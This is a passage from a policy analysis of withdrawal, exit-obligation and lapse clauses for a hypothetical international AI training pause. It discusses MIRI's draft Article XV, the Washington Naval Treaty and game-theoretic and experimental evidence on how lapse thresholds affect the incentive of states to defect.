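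These calculations also assume that B observes the limit until its notice runs out. Finke's construction times don't support that assumption, because B already has data centers. Scher and colleagues' draft lets members keep using existing AI models in monitored facilities, so B's chips would be installed and powered, and B would probably have staff who know how to run them. To resume training, B would mainly need software, data and people with recent experience. If it had prepared, it could plausibly resume within days or weeks, although Finke gives no estimate for a party that has kept its chips.

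With the chips in place, B could start training above the limit on the day it gave notice. The notice period would then depend on a promise from a government that had just said it wanted to leave. Inspectors would help because they could report an early start, but they could not stop B from collecting data, hiring researchers and testing its methods in small runs below the limit unless the agreement also prohibited those preparations. When the notice period ended, the inspectors would leave and B could train above the limit the next day.

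Only disabling or removing the hardware changes this. If B had to rebuild its data centers after leaving, Finke's construction figures suggest the work would take four to twelve months. A four-month notice period would bring the total delay to eight to sixteen months, plus the time B needed to obtain new chips. This could protect A better than a twelve-month notice period that left B's hardware in place.

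### Article XV of MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take this approach furthest. MIRI believes that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration. Article XV allows a state to withdraw under the usual supreme-interests wording, but it imposes more on a departing state than any of the treaties in the first table.

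The leaving state must give twelve months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would monitor chips and training under the agreement. Unlike the NPT, the article doesn't require the state to name the extraordinary events it is relying on. This omission is strange because the other parties might spend the year not knowing why the state was leaving, and could then hardly offer a remedy.

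During those twelve months, the leaving state must help the technical body and the members of the agreement's Executive Council certify that it will be unable to develop, train, post-train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. Post-training is further training that adapts or improves a finished model. The definition of dangerous AI includes any system above the agreement's thresholds. Besides the training limit, MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. D would therefore still be unable to do the main thing the agreement had prohibited after leaving it.

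To this end, the article requires D either to move all its covered chip clusters, and equipment such as advanced chip-making machines, out of its territory and into the control of someone the Executive Council approves, or to make them permanently inoperable. A covered cluster is any connected set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. This would leave D worse off than members, which may run existing models on large clusters under supervision, for medicine or industry.

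Finally, leaving doesn't protect D from force. Article XII of the draft lets parties take "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, when there is credible evidence that it is building superintelligence or is about to. These can include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centers. Outside emergencies, parties should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, and force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Under Article XV, a former member remains exposed to all these measures.

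An earlier version of the clause, *Article XV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same terms but gives the supervision to a single international agency. The later draft adds the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. That probably makes the supervision more credible to those two governments, since each could see what a leaving state did with its chips. But the Council decides by consensus, so if the United States left, for example, either country could block any destination the other proposed for the American chips. Destroying the chips would then be the only way to comply without an agreement between them.

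The draft also doesn't make the exit depend on the certificate. It obliges D to cooperate with certification during the twelve months, but has no provision keeping D a member if the inspectors haven't finished or if D has hidden some of its chips. On a plain reading, D could breach the agreement by obstructing certification for a year and still leave at the end. The drafters could close this gap by making withdrawal take effect after twelve months or on certification, whichever comes later.

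### What other treaties require after exit

Ordinary treaty law requires far less of a leaving state. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty keeps, by default, only the obligations that arose before its exit. The article also preserves any legal situation already created by performing the treaty. These rules apply unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise, so without such a term D would have no duty to admit inspectors after leaving.

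MIRI's draft stays within this rule more than it might seem to. Most of what it requires of D is due during the notice period, when D is still a party and owes full performance. If D has surrendered its chips by the day it leaves, the other states don't need any obligation that survives withdrawal. Article 70 would also give them an argument for keeping the chips, since the transfer was a legal situation created before D left, although a careful drafter would state in the treaty that they may keep them.

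The continued exposure to force has a weaker legal basis. Under Article XII, the parties promise one another not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate for it. After leaving, D would no longer be bound by that promise and could treat a strike on its data centers as an armed attack. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, despite its withdrawal from the NPT. But the UN Charter lets the Council sanction any state, whichever treaties it has joined. The case supports collective sanctions against a former member much better than it supports an attack by a single government.

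The arms-control idea closest to MIRI's proposed surrender of chips is that states leaving the NPT should return nuclear equipment they obtained from abroad. The Security Council endorsed a version of this in Resolution 1887 of 2009, which encouraged exporting states to reserve a right to demand the return of nuclear material and equipment if the buyer ended its inspection agreement with the IAEA. This is more modest than Article XV because it covers only what the buyer received from the supplier and depends on the terms of each sale, leaving the NPT's own exit clause unchanged. MIRI says its measures go beyond what it could readily find in past withdrawal clauses.

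A duty to return imports would affect the five states very unevenly. E, which has large data centers and few developers, might have bought nearly all its chips from A and would then lose most of them, while a state that made its own chips would lose none. No state could return the knowledge it had gained, or be trusted to delete every copy of a model it had trained.

Investment treaties have the strongest obligations that continue after exit. Huikuri and Shim note that the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in the energy sector, continues to apply to existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. Similar clauses in two-party investment treaties last ten, fifteen or twenty years, according to a description Helfer quotes. Lawyers often call such a clause a tail. It protects investors who committed their money while the treaty was in force, but doesn't stop the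 state from changing its policy toward new ones.

This suggests a narrower rule for an AI pause than MIRI's. The other four states held back their AI industries because D had promised to do the same. The agreement could protect them for a time after D leaves, perhaps by keeping inspectors in D's existing data centers for a year. D would be free to do as it likes with chips it acquires later. It could still respond to an outsider, though more slowly, and the others could see what it was doing with the old chips.

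An AI tail would be harder to enforce than an investment tail. An investor protected by an investment treaty can claim compensation from a government that mistreats it, sometimes in the billions of dollars. If D expelled the inspectors after leaving, A would have no similar way to make up for the months it had lost, and money would be a poor substitute for a technological lead. A would need to control something D still wanted, such as replacement chips or access to A's market.

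### Is Article XV still a right to leave?

Article XV is hardly a right of withdrawal in the ordinary sense. D may give up its membership, but only after giving up the ability to do most of what it might have wanted to leave for, and other states may bomb its data centers if it tries to regain that ability. The clause would be useless to a government facing the outsider in Finke's scenario, because the government would have to dismantle its own chips to leave and would then face the outsider with less computing power than before.

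MIRI's drafters accept most of this description and defend the result. They argue that if one state leaves to race toward superintelligence, others may follow, so the agreement "needs barriers to withdrawal". They also argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so no state can be allowed to build it, whatever its legal status. They say D's surrender of its chips is partly in its own interest, because the other states would have less reason to attack a country they knew couldn't build dangerous AI. If D wants different terms, it can negotiate them separately with the states concerned. Under Article XII, the whole coalition is supposed to deal with an outsider, so no member should need to leave to race it.

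The argument is consistent for anyone who shares its premise about superintelligence, since a free exit from an agreement to prevent human extinction would make little sense. But Scher and colleagues also hope for support from governments that are not worried about losing control of AI but want a halt because of unemployment, misuse or instability between states. Such a government may expect these dangers to become manageable in a few years. Article XV would hold it to an assessment of the risk that it never shared, and it could not wait for the agreement to expire because the duration is unlimited.

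The clause would also be least reliable against the states that matter most. E would probably give up its chips if both the United States and China insisted. But if the United States decided to leave, it is hard to see who could make it dismantle the world's largest AI industry, and a strike on American data centers would risk nuclear war. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to exit are difficult in practice. North Korea continued its weapons program despite sanctions, and it had far less power to resist than either the United States or China.

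They therefore mention some stronger measures, which their draft leaves out. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in the covered clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several parties to keep working, and the remaining parties would withhold it from a state that left. The parties could also put their main data centers in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy a departing owner's equipment.

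All three would work better than a duty to dismantle, because they don't rely on the leaving state to cooperate when it has least reason to. With chip licenses, B's restart time after leaving would be the time it took to produce new chips without the lock, so the notice period could be quite short without giving B a head start. But from the day it joined, each government would have to give a rival power over its computing infrastructure, including the chips that run its ordinary services. A kill switch could also be triggered by mistake, by a hacker or as a threat in an unrelated dispute. Finke also hopes for technical enforcement of this kind, but his own proposal assumes it won't be available.

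## When falling participation ends the pause for everyone

Suppose B has served its notice and left. Treaty law presumes that A, C, D and E are still bound, even if the pause now has fewer members than it needed to start.

### The default keeps the treaty in force

Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty among several states "does not terminate by reason only of the fact" that it now has fewer parties than it needed to enter into force. The parties can agree otherwise only in the treaty itself. The rule comes almost unchanged from the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 1966.

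The Commission reasoned that the number of parties a treaty needs to enter into force concerns only how the treaty starts. Negotiators who wanted that number to be a continuing condition could easily have said so in the treaty. Some treaties that needed only a few parties to start did provide that they would end if participation fell below the same number, but this was not regular practice for treaties that needed ten or twenty. Most treaties left the point open, so the Commission proposed a general rule.

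According to the International Law Commission, states that don't want to continue with fewer partners can end the treaty together or withdraw one by one. Both options are slow in an AI pause. B can block a joint decision until its notice runs out, and it may well do so because it gains from keeping its rivals bound. If A withdraws on its own, its notice period starts later than B's.

There may be an exception for treaties that require named states to join before they enter into force, such as the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. Helfer cites a legal commentary that assumes such a treaty ends if one of those states later withdraws. A could therefore argue that B's departure ends any pause that needed B to start. But nobody has tested this on the test-ban treaty, which has never entered into force, and Article 55 doesn't mention named states. If A relied on this argument to resume training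 and was wrong, it would be in breach.

One existing AI proposal leaves the default in place. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty that would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. It lets a party leave on six months' notice under a supreme-interests clause, but it has no lapse clause. If the United States, China and thirty other countries joined and the first two then left, the thirty would still have to observe the cap. That may be what Miotti wants, since he considers AI above the cap dangerous in anyone's hands. But a government that joined only because its rivals did would see the lack of a lapse clause as a serious gap.

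### Treaties with a minimum membership

Some treaties do set a minimum number of parties. The International Law Commission quotes the 1952 convention on the political rights of women, which ends when a withdrawal that leaves fewer than six parties takes effect. A customs convention on commercial road vehicles sets the minimum at five, and a convention on registering inland vessels sets it at three.

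The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) needed twenty parties to enter into force, which it did in January 1951. Under Article XV, it "shall cease to be in force" if withdrawals leave fewer than sixteen.

The convention also limits when parties can leave. It first ran for ten years and now renews every five. A party that wants to leave must give notice at least six months before the current period ends, or it stays for another five years. The convention can therefore lapse only at the end of a period, and the next one ends in January 2031. An AI pause with fixed exit dates would let its members see well in advance how many were staying. Five-year periods would be far too long, though, because a state that missed the deadline by a day would have to wait five and a half years to leave, so a yearly exit date would be more realistic.

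All four conventions count every party equally. That suits a human-rights treaty, where a state's duties are mostly toward people and one departure hardly changes what the others have to do. An AI pause is closer to a climate agreement, in which some members matter much more than others. The Paris Agreement could not take effect until 55 parties that together produced 55 percent of the world's emissions had joined, but it has no matching rule for ending. Finke finds that its only termination provision is the article on withdrawal, so the agreement continued when the United States left.

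Finke also concludes that none of the treaties he surveyed specifies criteria for voiding the entire treaty. That seems slightly too strong, because his survey includes the Washington Naval Treaty, which a single party could end for everyone.

### How Japan's notice ended the Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It kept the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. Its activation threshold was ratification by all five signatories, and it took effect on 17 August 1923, according to the UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1922).

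Article XXIII set the lapse threshold at five as well. The treaty would run until the end of 1936 and would terminate then "as regards all the Contracting Powers" if any party gave notice at least two years earlier. If none did, it would continue until two years after a party gave notice.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on the earliest possible date. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system and could not accept the treaty's continuation. He added that Japan had no intention of expanding its navy and hoped for a fairer treaty.

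In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1934), accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. He pointed out that the limits remained in force for two more years, giving the governments time to negotiate.

Article XXIII also required all the parties to meet within a year of the notice. The conference opened in London on 9 December 1935, according to the US State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*, about three weeks before the deadline. Japan asked for a common upper limit for the main fleets. The American delegation objected that equal fleets would make Japan superior, because the countries had different needs and vulnerabilities. On 15 January 1936 the Japanese delegates walked out. The remaining powers then negotiated a weaker treaty, which Japan refused to join.

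Japan walked out despite the prospect of losing an arms race, and its departure caused little alarm at the time. American and British leaders were confident that they would win any such race, according to the US Naval Institute. The Spectator's *Japan and the Naval Conference* (1936) predicted that the United States would build enough ships to keep its margin and that Japan would strain its finances trying to catch up.

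Article XXIII solved a problem that the default rule leaves open. It gave Japan no legal head start, since all five navies had to observe the limits until midnight on 31 December 1936 and all were free the next day. But it did not stop them from preparing. Time magazine reported that Britain's navy minister had asked Parliament for another $51.5 million for 1936, on top of the $345 million already budgeted. A few weeks' advantage also meant little when a battleship took years to build, but it could matter much more in AI.

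The disadvantage was that the whole treaty ended, including parts that had little to do with Japan's complaint. Article XIX had barred Britain, the United States and Japan from extending their fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. In 1936 Britain proposed renewing only this article. The US State Department refused because it thought it unwise to settle one part of the political situation while the rest remained unsettled. Ashburton Guardian's *Powers and the Pacific* (1936), a New Zealand newspaper editorial, expressed regret at the decision and fear of serious consequences. An AI pause could lose its inspections and emergency hotlines in the same way if one treaty contained both them and the compute limit. The drafters could avoid this by stating which articles survive a lapse.

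### What the lapse trigger could measure

An AI pause could lapse when it has too few members, when its members hold too little of the world's frontier compute, or when a named power leaves. The same withdrawal can end the pause under one of these clauses but not under another. In an invented example, member A has 45 percent of the world's frontier compute, B has 27, E has 13, C has 6, D has 4, and outsiders have 5. The table compares a clause that requires at least three members, one that requires at least 70 percent of compute, and one that requires both A and B.

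| Event | Members left | Their share of compute | At least three members | At least 70 percent | Both A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D leaves | 4 | 91% | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| B leaves | 4 | 68% | Continues | Lapses | Lapses |
| C, D and E leave | 2 | 72% | Lapses | Continues | Continues |
| Nobody leaves, but outsiders' compute grows ninefold | 5 | 68% | Continues | Lapses | Continues |

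If the pause depends on a simple count of members, A, C, D and E remain under the limit when B leaves, while the second-largest AI power trains freely. If the three smaller states leave, the pause ends even though A and B may both want to keep it. A could also manipulate the count by persuading three dependent allies to leave, freeing itself from the limit without giving notice. Conversely, if ten states without data centers joined, the number of members would stay above three even if A and B both left.

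The share of compute is closer to what the members care about, and it is the only one of these measures that responds to an outsider's growth. It is also the hardest to establish. After C, D and E leave, A and B appear to hold 72 percent, but if the outsiders have twice as much compute as everyone thinks, the share is 69 percent and the pause has lapsed. Members could also distort the figures. Miotti's draft has states report the amount and location of their own large concentrations of AI hardware. If A wanted the pause to end, it could report 35 units of compute instead of 45, which would also lower the share to 69 percent.

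Even honest governments would need to agree on units. The naval powers did this in 1922, when they defined a ship's standard weight and the number of pounds in a ton in their treaty. Miotti's draft counts arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, although developers commonly train AI models with less precise numbers, which specialized chips process many times faster. Two countries with different kinds of chips could swap places in the ranking depending on which arithmetic the treaty counted.

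The parties could reduce these disputes by giving each state a fixed weight at signing and revising the weights once a year. They could then tell whether the pause had lapsed just by adding up the weights of the remaining members. They would still argue about compute, but mostly when no state had announced that it was leaving. However, the weights could be up to a year out of date, so they might not reflect an outsider that was building quickly.

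A lapse clause can name the states whose withdrawal would end the pause. This avoids having to measure participation, since everyone knows whether a named state is still a party. The objection is that it gives each named state a veto over the pause, which the state could use to demand concessions in return for staying. Finke notices a similar effect in another proposal, under which an AI agreement could end only once a joint global AI project existed. Any state that had to take part in that project would have considerable influence over how long the agreement lasted.

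The clause probably adds little to this power in A's case, because the other states would be unlikely to hold back for long while the largest AI power trained, whatever their treaty required. It adds more in B's case, because the others might have been willing to continue without B. The list of names can also go out of date. If C overtook B during a long pause, C's departure would do more damage than B's but would not trigger the clause.

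Naming the two countries still seems the best choice for a pause that depends mainly on them. A share threshold high enough to be triggered by either country's departure would usually produce the same result, but leave more room for argument about the date. For smaller members and outsiders, the parties could use a compute threshold that requires them to meet and decide whether to continue, so that a disputed estimate would not end the pause by itself.

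### Why a pause may need fewer members to continue than to start

If the pause needs as many members to continue as to start, and it starts with the minimum, the first departure ends it, however unimportant the departing state is. Requiring, for example, four members to start but only three to continue avoids this. It also prevents the pause from stopping and restarting whenever one undecided state leaves and rejoins.

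The members also know more after two years. Before the pause starts, A has only the others' promises, but by then it has inspection records. A may value three partners that have demonstrably kept to the limit more than four that have only promised to.

When a pause needs fewer members to continue than to start, the usual worry is that a state that joined because three others were bound may end up with only two others bound. The state would have accepted this possibility when it signed, but its legislature might refuse to approve such terms. The naval powers avoided the problem by requiring all five to start and all five to continue, which made sense because each government measured its fleet against particular rivals. A pause among five equally matched AI powers might need the same rule, but one with two leaders and three followers probably would not.

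A lapse threshold can be higher than the activation threshold if it takes effect after a delay. Without the delay, the pause would end as soon as it began. For example, A and B could start the pause by themselves, and it would lapse after two years unless C, D and E had joined. The two leaders could then act quickly without committing to hold back indefinitely while the others caught up.

### Who declares the lapse, and when it takes effect

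When the trigger is a number of parties or a named power, the official who keeps the treaty's records can establish whether the pause has lapsed. The UN Secretary-General does this for the genocide convention and must notify all UN members if it ends. The American government did it for the naval treaty, passing each notice on to the other powers and telling them the date. The treaty also covered notice by the United States itself, which would have to inform the other powers' diplomats in Washington. The notice would take effect on the day it did so.

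A compute threshold needs a technical body to make the estimate, and the parties have to decide whether the pause can lapse without that body's ruling. If it can, A might resume training in the belief that the pause had lapsed, while C regarded A as in breach. Requiring a ruling gives everyone the same date but allows the body to delay. The treaty could set a deadline, such as 30 days, and say whether the pause continues or lapses if the body misses it. Members that prefer the specified outcome would then have a reason to stall.

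The clause should also settle whether a cheating member still counts as a member. Under Article XV of the genocide convention, only formal withdrawals reduce the number of parties. If an AI pause used similar wording, B could openly train in breach of it, or announce that it was suspending its participation, and the pause would still formally have five members. The drafters could exclude from the count any party that the technical body has found in serious breach. But a finding against B could end the pause for everyone, so the body might hesitate to make one.

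The genocide and women's rights conventions both lapse when the decisive withdrawal takes effect, so the notice period gives everyone else warning. The parties might want extra time after that to find a replacement, but every extra month would add to B's head start. The search for a replacement should therefore take place during the notice period, as the London conference did, so that the pause lapses on the day B leaves.

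Even then, the remaining members could satisfy the clause with recruits who hardly make up for B. They hold 68 percent of compute after B leaves, so outsiders with a little over 2 percent would bring them back above 70 and keep the pause going. A short notice period also leaves little time for recruitment. Under Miotti's draft, a new member would be bound 30 days after formally joining, but its government would need approval at home before it could join. The naval powers took eighteen months to bring their treaty into force after signing it.

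### Whether a lapsed pause can revive

Once a treaty has ended, its former parties normally need a new agreement to restore it. This can be difficult even when one party is keen to keep a provision, as the American refusal to renew the Pacific article shows. Governments had more success with rules unrelated to fleet size. In November 1936, less than two months before the limits ended, they signed a separate document on the submarine-warfare rules of a 1930 naval treaty, according to the US State Department.

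An AI pause could include a revival clause, under which the compute limit would apply again if at least four states, including A and B, agreed to it within a year. If the states had ratified this clause along with the rest of the treaty, they might not need to ratify it again. (Strictly, the agreement would then stay in being and only the limit would be suspended.)

But the terms might no longer suit the parties. If B had trained a much better model in the meantime, A would have to accept a lead it had previously refused, and B would want terms that reflected its new position. Japan also objected in 1934 to a ratio that the parties had fixed in different circumstances. The best chance of reviving the pause is probably in the first weeks, before any state has finished a large training run.

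## How the lapse rule changes the incentive to defect

The lapse rule also affects whether a state wants to leave. If the pause continues without D, D can train freely and still benefit from the others' restraint. It loses that advantage if its withdrawal frees every rival. Game theorists have studied this difference since the 1980s, mostly in cartels and environmental treaties.

### The gamma and delta games

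Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, developed a theory of which groups form and hold together when players can choose their partners. Such a theory needs a rule for what happens to a group when one member leaves, and they proposed two, which Abe (2019) restates in *Stable Coalition Structures*. Each rule defines a game in which all players simultaneously name the group they want to belong to. In the gamma game, a group forms only if every player in it names exactly that group. If one names a different group, the others each end up alone. In the delta game, all the players who name the same group end up together, even if some of the partners they named chose differently.

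In Abe's three-player example, players 1 and 2 name the group of all three, but player 3 names only itself and player 2. Nobody gets a partner in the gamma game, while in the delta game players 1 and 2 form a pair and player 3 is alone.

If D leaves the five-state pause, A, B, C and E each act alone in the gamma game, as they would under a lapse threshold of five. In the delta game, the four stay together, as they do by default under treaty law. A lapse threshold of three or four combines the two, because the pause survives as long as at least that many states remain and breaks up completely once fewer do.

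In either game, an arrangement is stable if no player can do better by changing its choices and no group of players can make all its members better off by changing theirs. Whether a pause is stable depends on what a leaver expects the others to do, so the same pause can be stable in the gamma game and unstable in the delta game.

Economists who study environmental treaties have disagreed along these lines. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, describe two competing concepts of stability. Their own theory, from the 1990s, follows the gamma game, in which a state considering leaving a treaty expects the remaining members to act separately afterwards, whether or not this is in their interest.

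*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) is closer to the delta game. No outside authority can enforce a treaty between states, so Barrett asks which agreements are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his model, a country considering leaving expects the remaining members to keep cooperating as far as that still suits them. Barrett concluded that when many countries share a resource, a self-enforcing agreement can do little better than no agreement.

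### A worked example with five parties

Suppose the five parties are equally important. Each party that pauses gives all five, including itself, a benefit of 3 from lower risk and more time to prepare. It also loses 7 in income and military advantage. If *s* parties pause, each of them gets 3*s* − 7, and each party outside the pause gets 3*s*. No party would pause alone, because it would gain 3 and lose 7.

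| Parties pausing | Each pausing party gets | Each other party gets | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | – | 40 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 32 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 24 |
| 2 | −1 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | −4 | 3 | 8 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A party that leaves while the others continue always gains 4, because it no longer loses 7 by pausing and gives up only the benefit of 3 from its own restraint. If it leaves a full pause, its payoff rises from 8 to 12, while the payoff of each of the other four drops to 5.

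With a lapse threshold of five, leaving ends the pause and the leaver gets 0 instead of 8, so nobody leaves. A breakaway group couldn't do better either. Three parties that left together and paused among themselves would get 2 each, and four would get 5 each.

With a threshold of three, the first party to leave gets 12 instead of 8. A second can then leave and get 9 instead of 5. A third would end the pause by leaving and get 0 instead of 2, so the remaining three stay. Membership has then shrunk to the threshold, and the total payoff has fallen from 40 to 24, with 18 going to the two parties that left.

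In a pause with a threshold of three, nobody wants to be among the last three parties, so each also has a reason to leave early. McEvoy studied voluntary coalitions that don't need everyone to join, and likewise predicted that players would hurry to opt out first and leave the undecided ones to bear the cost. In his experiments, people rushed more when free riding was more profitable. Several governments might therefore give notice on the first day the treaty allowed it.

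Barrett's approach also leads to three members in this example, even if the treaty has no lapse clause and members can leave freely. If only two parties paused, each would lose 1, so each of the three members knows that the other two would stop pausing if it left. The number stays at three however many parties there are. With twenty parties and the same benefit and cost, only three would pause, and the total net benefit would be 159 out of a possible 1,060. The problem is less severe for AI because there are few leading powers. With five parties, three pausing would still achieve 24 out of a possible 40.

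Some laboratory evidence supports this pessimism. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players joined a coalition whose rules made members take full account of the benefits to one another.

### Would the remaining four really stop?

A lapse threshold of five deters D only if D believes the pause will end when it leaves. But if D leaves, the other four get 5 each by continuing the pause and 0 by racing, so all four would rather continue. If D expects them to find a way to do so, it expects to get 12 by leaving.

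Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, raise the same doubt. Players who care only about their own payoff would have to commit to rejecting every group smaller than the full one, even though some of those groups would still benefit them. In one of Barrett's two models, countries deal with one another repeatedly, and their agreement must pass a related test. It must be renegotiation-proof, which roughly means that after a violation they would not all prefer to call off the punishment and start again. A lapse that lowers the payoff of each of the four remaining parties by 5 seems to fail this test.

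So the threat that deters everyone is also hard to believe. A threshold of three departures avoids this problem, because the two remaining parties would want to stop pausing anyway. But it lets two parties leave without ending the pause, to the others' disadvantage.

An automatic lapse clause is more convincing than one that needs a vote, since the four remaining members would vote to continue. But it ends only the existing treaty, and the four could start negotiating a new one immediately. Suppose D's payoff is 0 a year while everyone races, 12 a year once the others have a new pause, and 8 a year if it stays in the original treaty. D then gains by leaving unless the race lasts more than a third of the period it cares about. For a government that looks ten years ahead, that is three years and four months. The naval powers needed eighteen months to bring their treaty into force, and a race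 of that length would not be enough to deter D.

A revival clause further weakens the threat of a lapse, because the remaining parties could restore the limit within weeks. The drafters could require all five parties, including D, to agree to a revival, but they can't stop the other four governments from signing a new agreement. But a race may do damage that a new pause cannot undo, since every party will have trained better models by then. That gives D more reason to fear a lapse and also makes a lapse more harmful to the others.

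### What people do in the laboratory

People may carry out a threat that leaves them worse off if they resent the free rider enough. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl tested a similar situation with students in Amsterdam. In each of 20 rounds, the same four players received 20 points each and could contribute them to a common fund. Each point in the fund returned 0.4 points to every player in one treatment and 0.65 in the other. Before contributing, the players said whether they were willing to bind themselves to contribute everything. The willing players then learned how many they were and voted on whether to go ahead, and a single vote against blocked the commitment. If they went ahead, the members split a fee of 2 points. Anyone who had stayed out could keep their points and still benefit from the fund.

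In the 0.4 treatment, three players who went ahead without the fourth earned about 23 points each, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The fourth earned 44 by contributing nothing. When exactly three players were willing, which happened in 65 cases, they went ahead only 23 percent of the time. When all four were willing, they went ahead 69 percent of the time overall and 94 percent in the last five rounds. In the 0.65 treatment, over all rounds, players went ahead 37 percent of the time when exactly three were willing and 91 percent when all four were.

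The refusal rate of 77 percent suggests that people do refuse to continue without a missing member, which would make the threat to lapse more believable than the payoffs suggest. This evidence is weaker than it looks because one objector could block the other two, so the rate doesn't mean that 77 percent of the players objected. If the three voted independently, the result would be the same with about 61 percent of individual votes in favor of continuing.

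Players also lost little by refusing, because they kept making small voluntary contributions when the vote failed. The average contributions that Kosfeld and colleagues report imply that players in the 0.4 treatment earned about 22.5 points after a failed vote, less than a point below what each of three members earned. In the AI example, by contrast, the four remaining parties would each lose 5 and get nothing.

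Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unfairness. In their model, a player subtracts from its own payoff some multiple of the average amount by which the other players are ahead. In the 0.4 treatment, a multiple of 0.48 was enough to make a player reject a group of three. In the AI example, the multiple would have to exceed 2.9, about six times as much, for a party to prefer lapse to a pause by four parties. If two parties had left, 0.57 would be enough, because the three remaining parties get only 2 each while the two that left get 9 each.

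The experiment also differs from an AI pause in that the players decided whether to start an arrangement without everyone, and nobody left one already in progress. Four governments that have built an inspection system and two years of trust may be more reluctant to give them up than three students are to forgo a round.

In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) had 72 subjects, in fixed groups of six, vote on how many members an agreement would need. The subjects then decided one by one whether to join, seeing how many others had joined or refused. The threshold applied automatically, so nobody contributed if too few joined. As in the AI example, each contribution benefited everyone but cost the contributor more than it returned to them. Here it gave everyone 4.5 and cost the contributor 10, so the smallest profitable group had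 three members.

When every contribution was useful, groups adopted an automatic threshold of six, the strictest available, in 72 percent of rounds, and the full coalition formed in a clear majority of those rounds. In other treatments, only the first three contributions had any value, so the most efficient result was for three players to contribute and three to free-ride. Groups then adopted a threshold of three in 49 percent of rounds and six in 26 percent. Even when they adopted three, the three-member agreement formed only about half the time, because some players refused to be among the contributors.

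In half the groups, members also benefited unequally, with three gaining 5 from each contribution and the other three gaining 4. This made little difference to how they voted. But the leading AI powers and other countries are far more unequal, so the result is weak evidence of whether the United States and a country without its own developers would agree on a threshold.

In these experiments members could not break their promise once the agreement was in force. McEvoy (2008) and his colleagues allowed violations and made members pay for enforcement. Contributions fell, partly because many members cheated and partly because the smallest worthwhile coalition became larger. In the AI example, if inspections cost each party 2.5, three pausing parties would lose 0.5 each, so a pause would need at least four members to be worth keeping. When the researchers required everyone to join, average contributions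 rose significantly.

A rule that everyone must join is much harder to satisfy in larger groups. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld repeated the Amsterdam design with 308 students in groups of four, eight or twelve. They adjusted the payoffs so that an agreement covering the same share of the group was equally profitable at every size. Groups of four formed a binding agreement in 39 percent of rounds, groups of eight in 15 percent and groups of twelve in 11 percent.

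The researchers traced most of this decline to a minority of players. About 20 percent of players always voted against an agreement that covered most but not all of the group, and this share did not change significantly with group size. But the share of groups with at least one such player rose from 42 percent in groups of four to 90 percent in groups of twelve, and under unanimity one was enough to block the agreement.

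Detemple and Kosfeld also show how well refusing an incomplete agreement pressures holdouts to join. After a group had rejected an agreement that covered most of its members, a player who had stayed out joined in the next round 45 percent of the time in groups of four, but only 28 percent of the time in the larger groups. Threatening to end an agreement over one missing member therefore has some effect in a small group, but even there more than half of the holdouts stayed out. This is a reason to apply a strict lapse threshold in an AI pause only to the few leading powers, not to dozens of signatories.

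### What a strict threshold costs when departures are accidental

Deterrence works only on a party that weighs the consequences of leaving. A party may leave regardless of them, because a new government promised its voters to withdraw or a court ruled that the state never joined properly. Suppose each of the five parties has a 5 percent chance per year of leaving for such a reason, independently of the others. With a lapse threshold of five, the pause lasts the year only if all five stay, which has a probability of 0.95^5, or about 77 percent. With a threshold of four, the pause also continues if any one party leaves.

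| Lapse threshold | Pause survives one year | Pause survives five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 28% |
| 4 | 98% | 68% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 92% |

On these figures, a strict threshold looks too risky for a pause longer than a year or two. A party that never intended to leave would probably see the pause end within five years because of an election in another member country.

But the table includes only accidents. With a threshold of four, a party that leaves deliberately can expect a payoff of about 9.8 in the first year, compared with 7.5 if it stays. The pause then lapses if any of the other four leaves, so its chance of surviving the year is 81 percent, hardly better than the 77 percent with a threshold of five. The expected payoff averaged over all five parties is then 5.2, which is lower than the 6.2 with a threshold of five, where nobody leaves deliberately.

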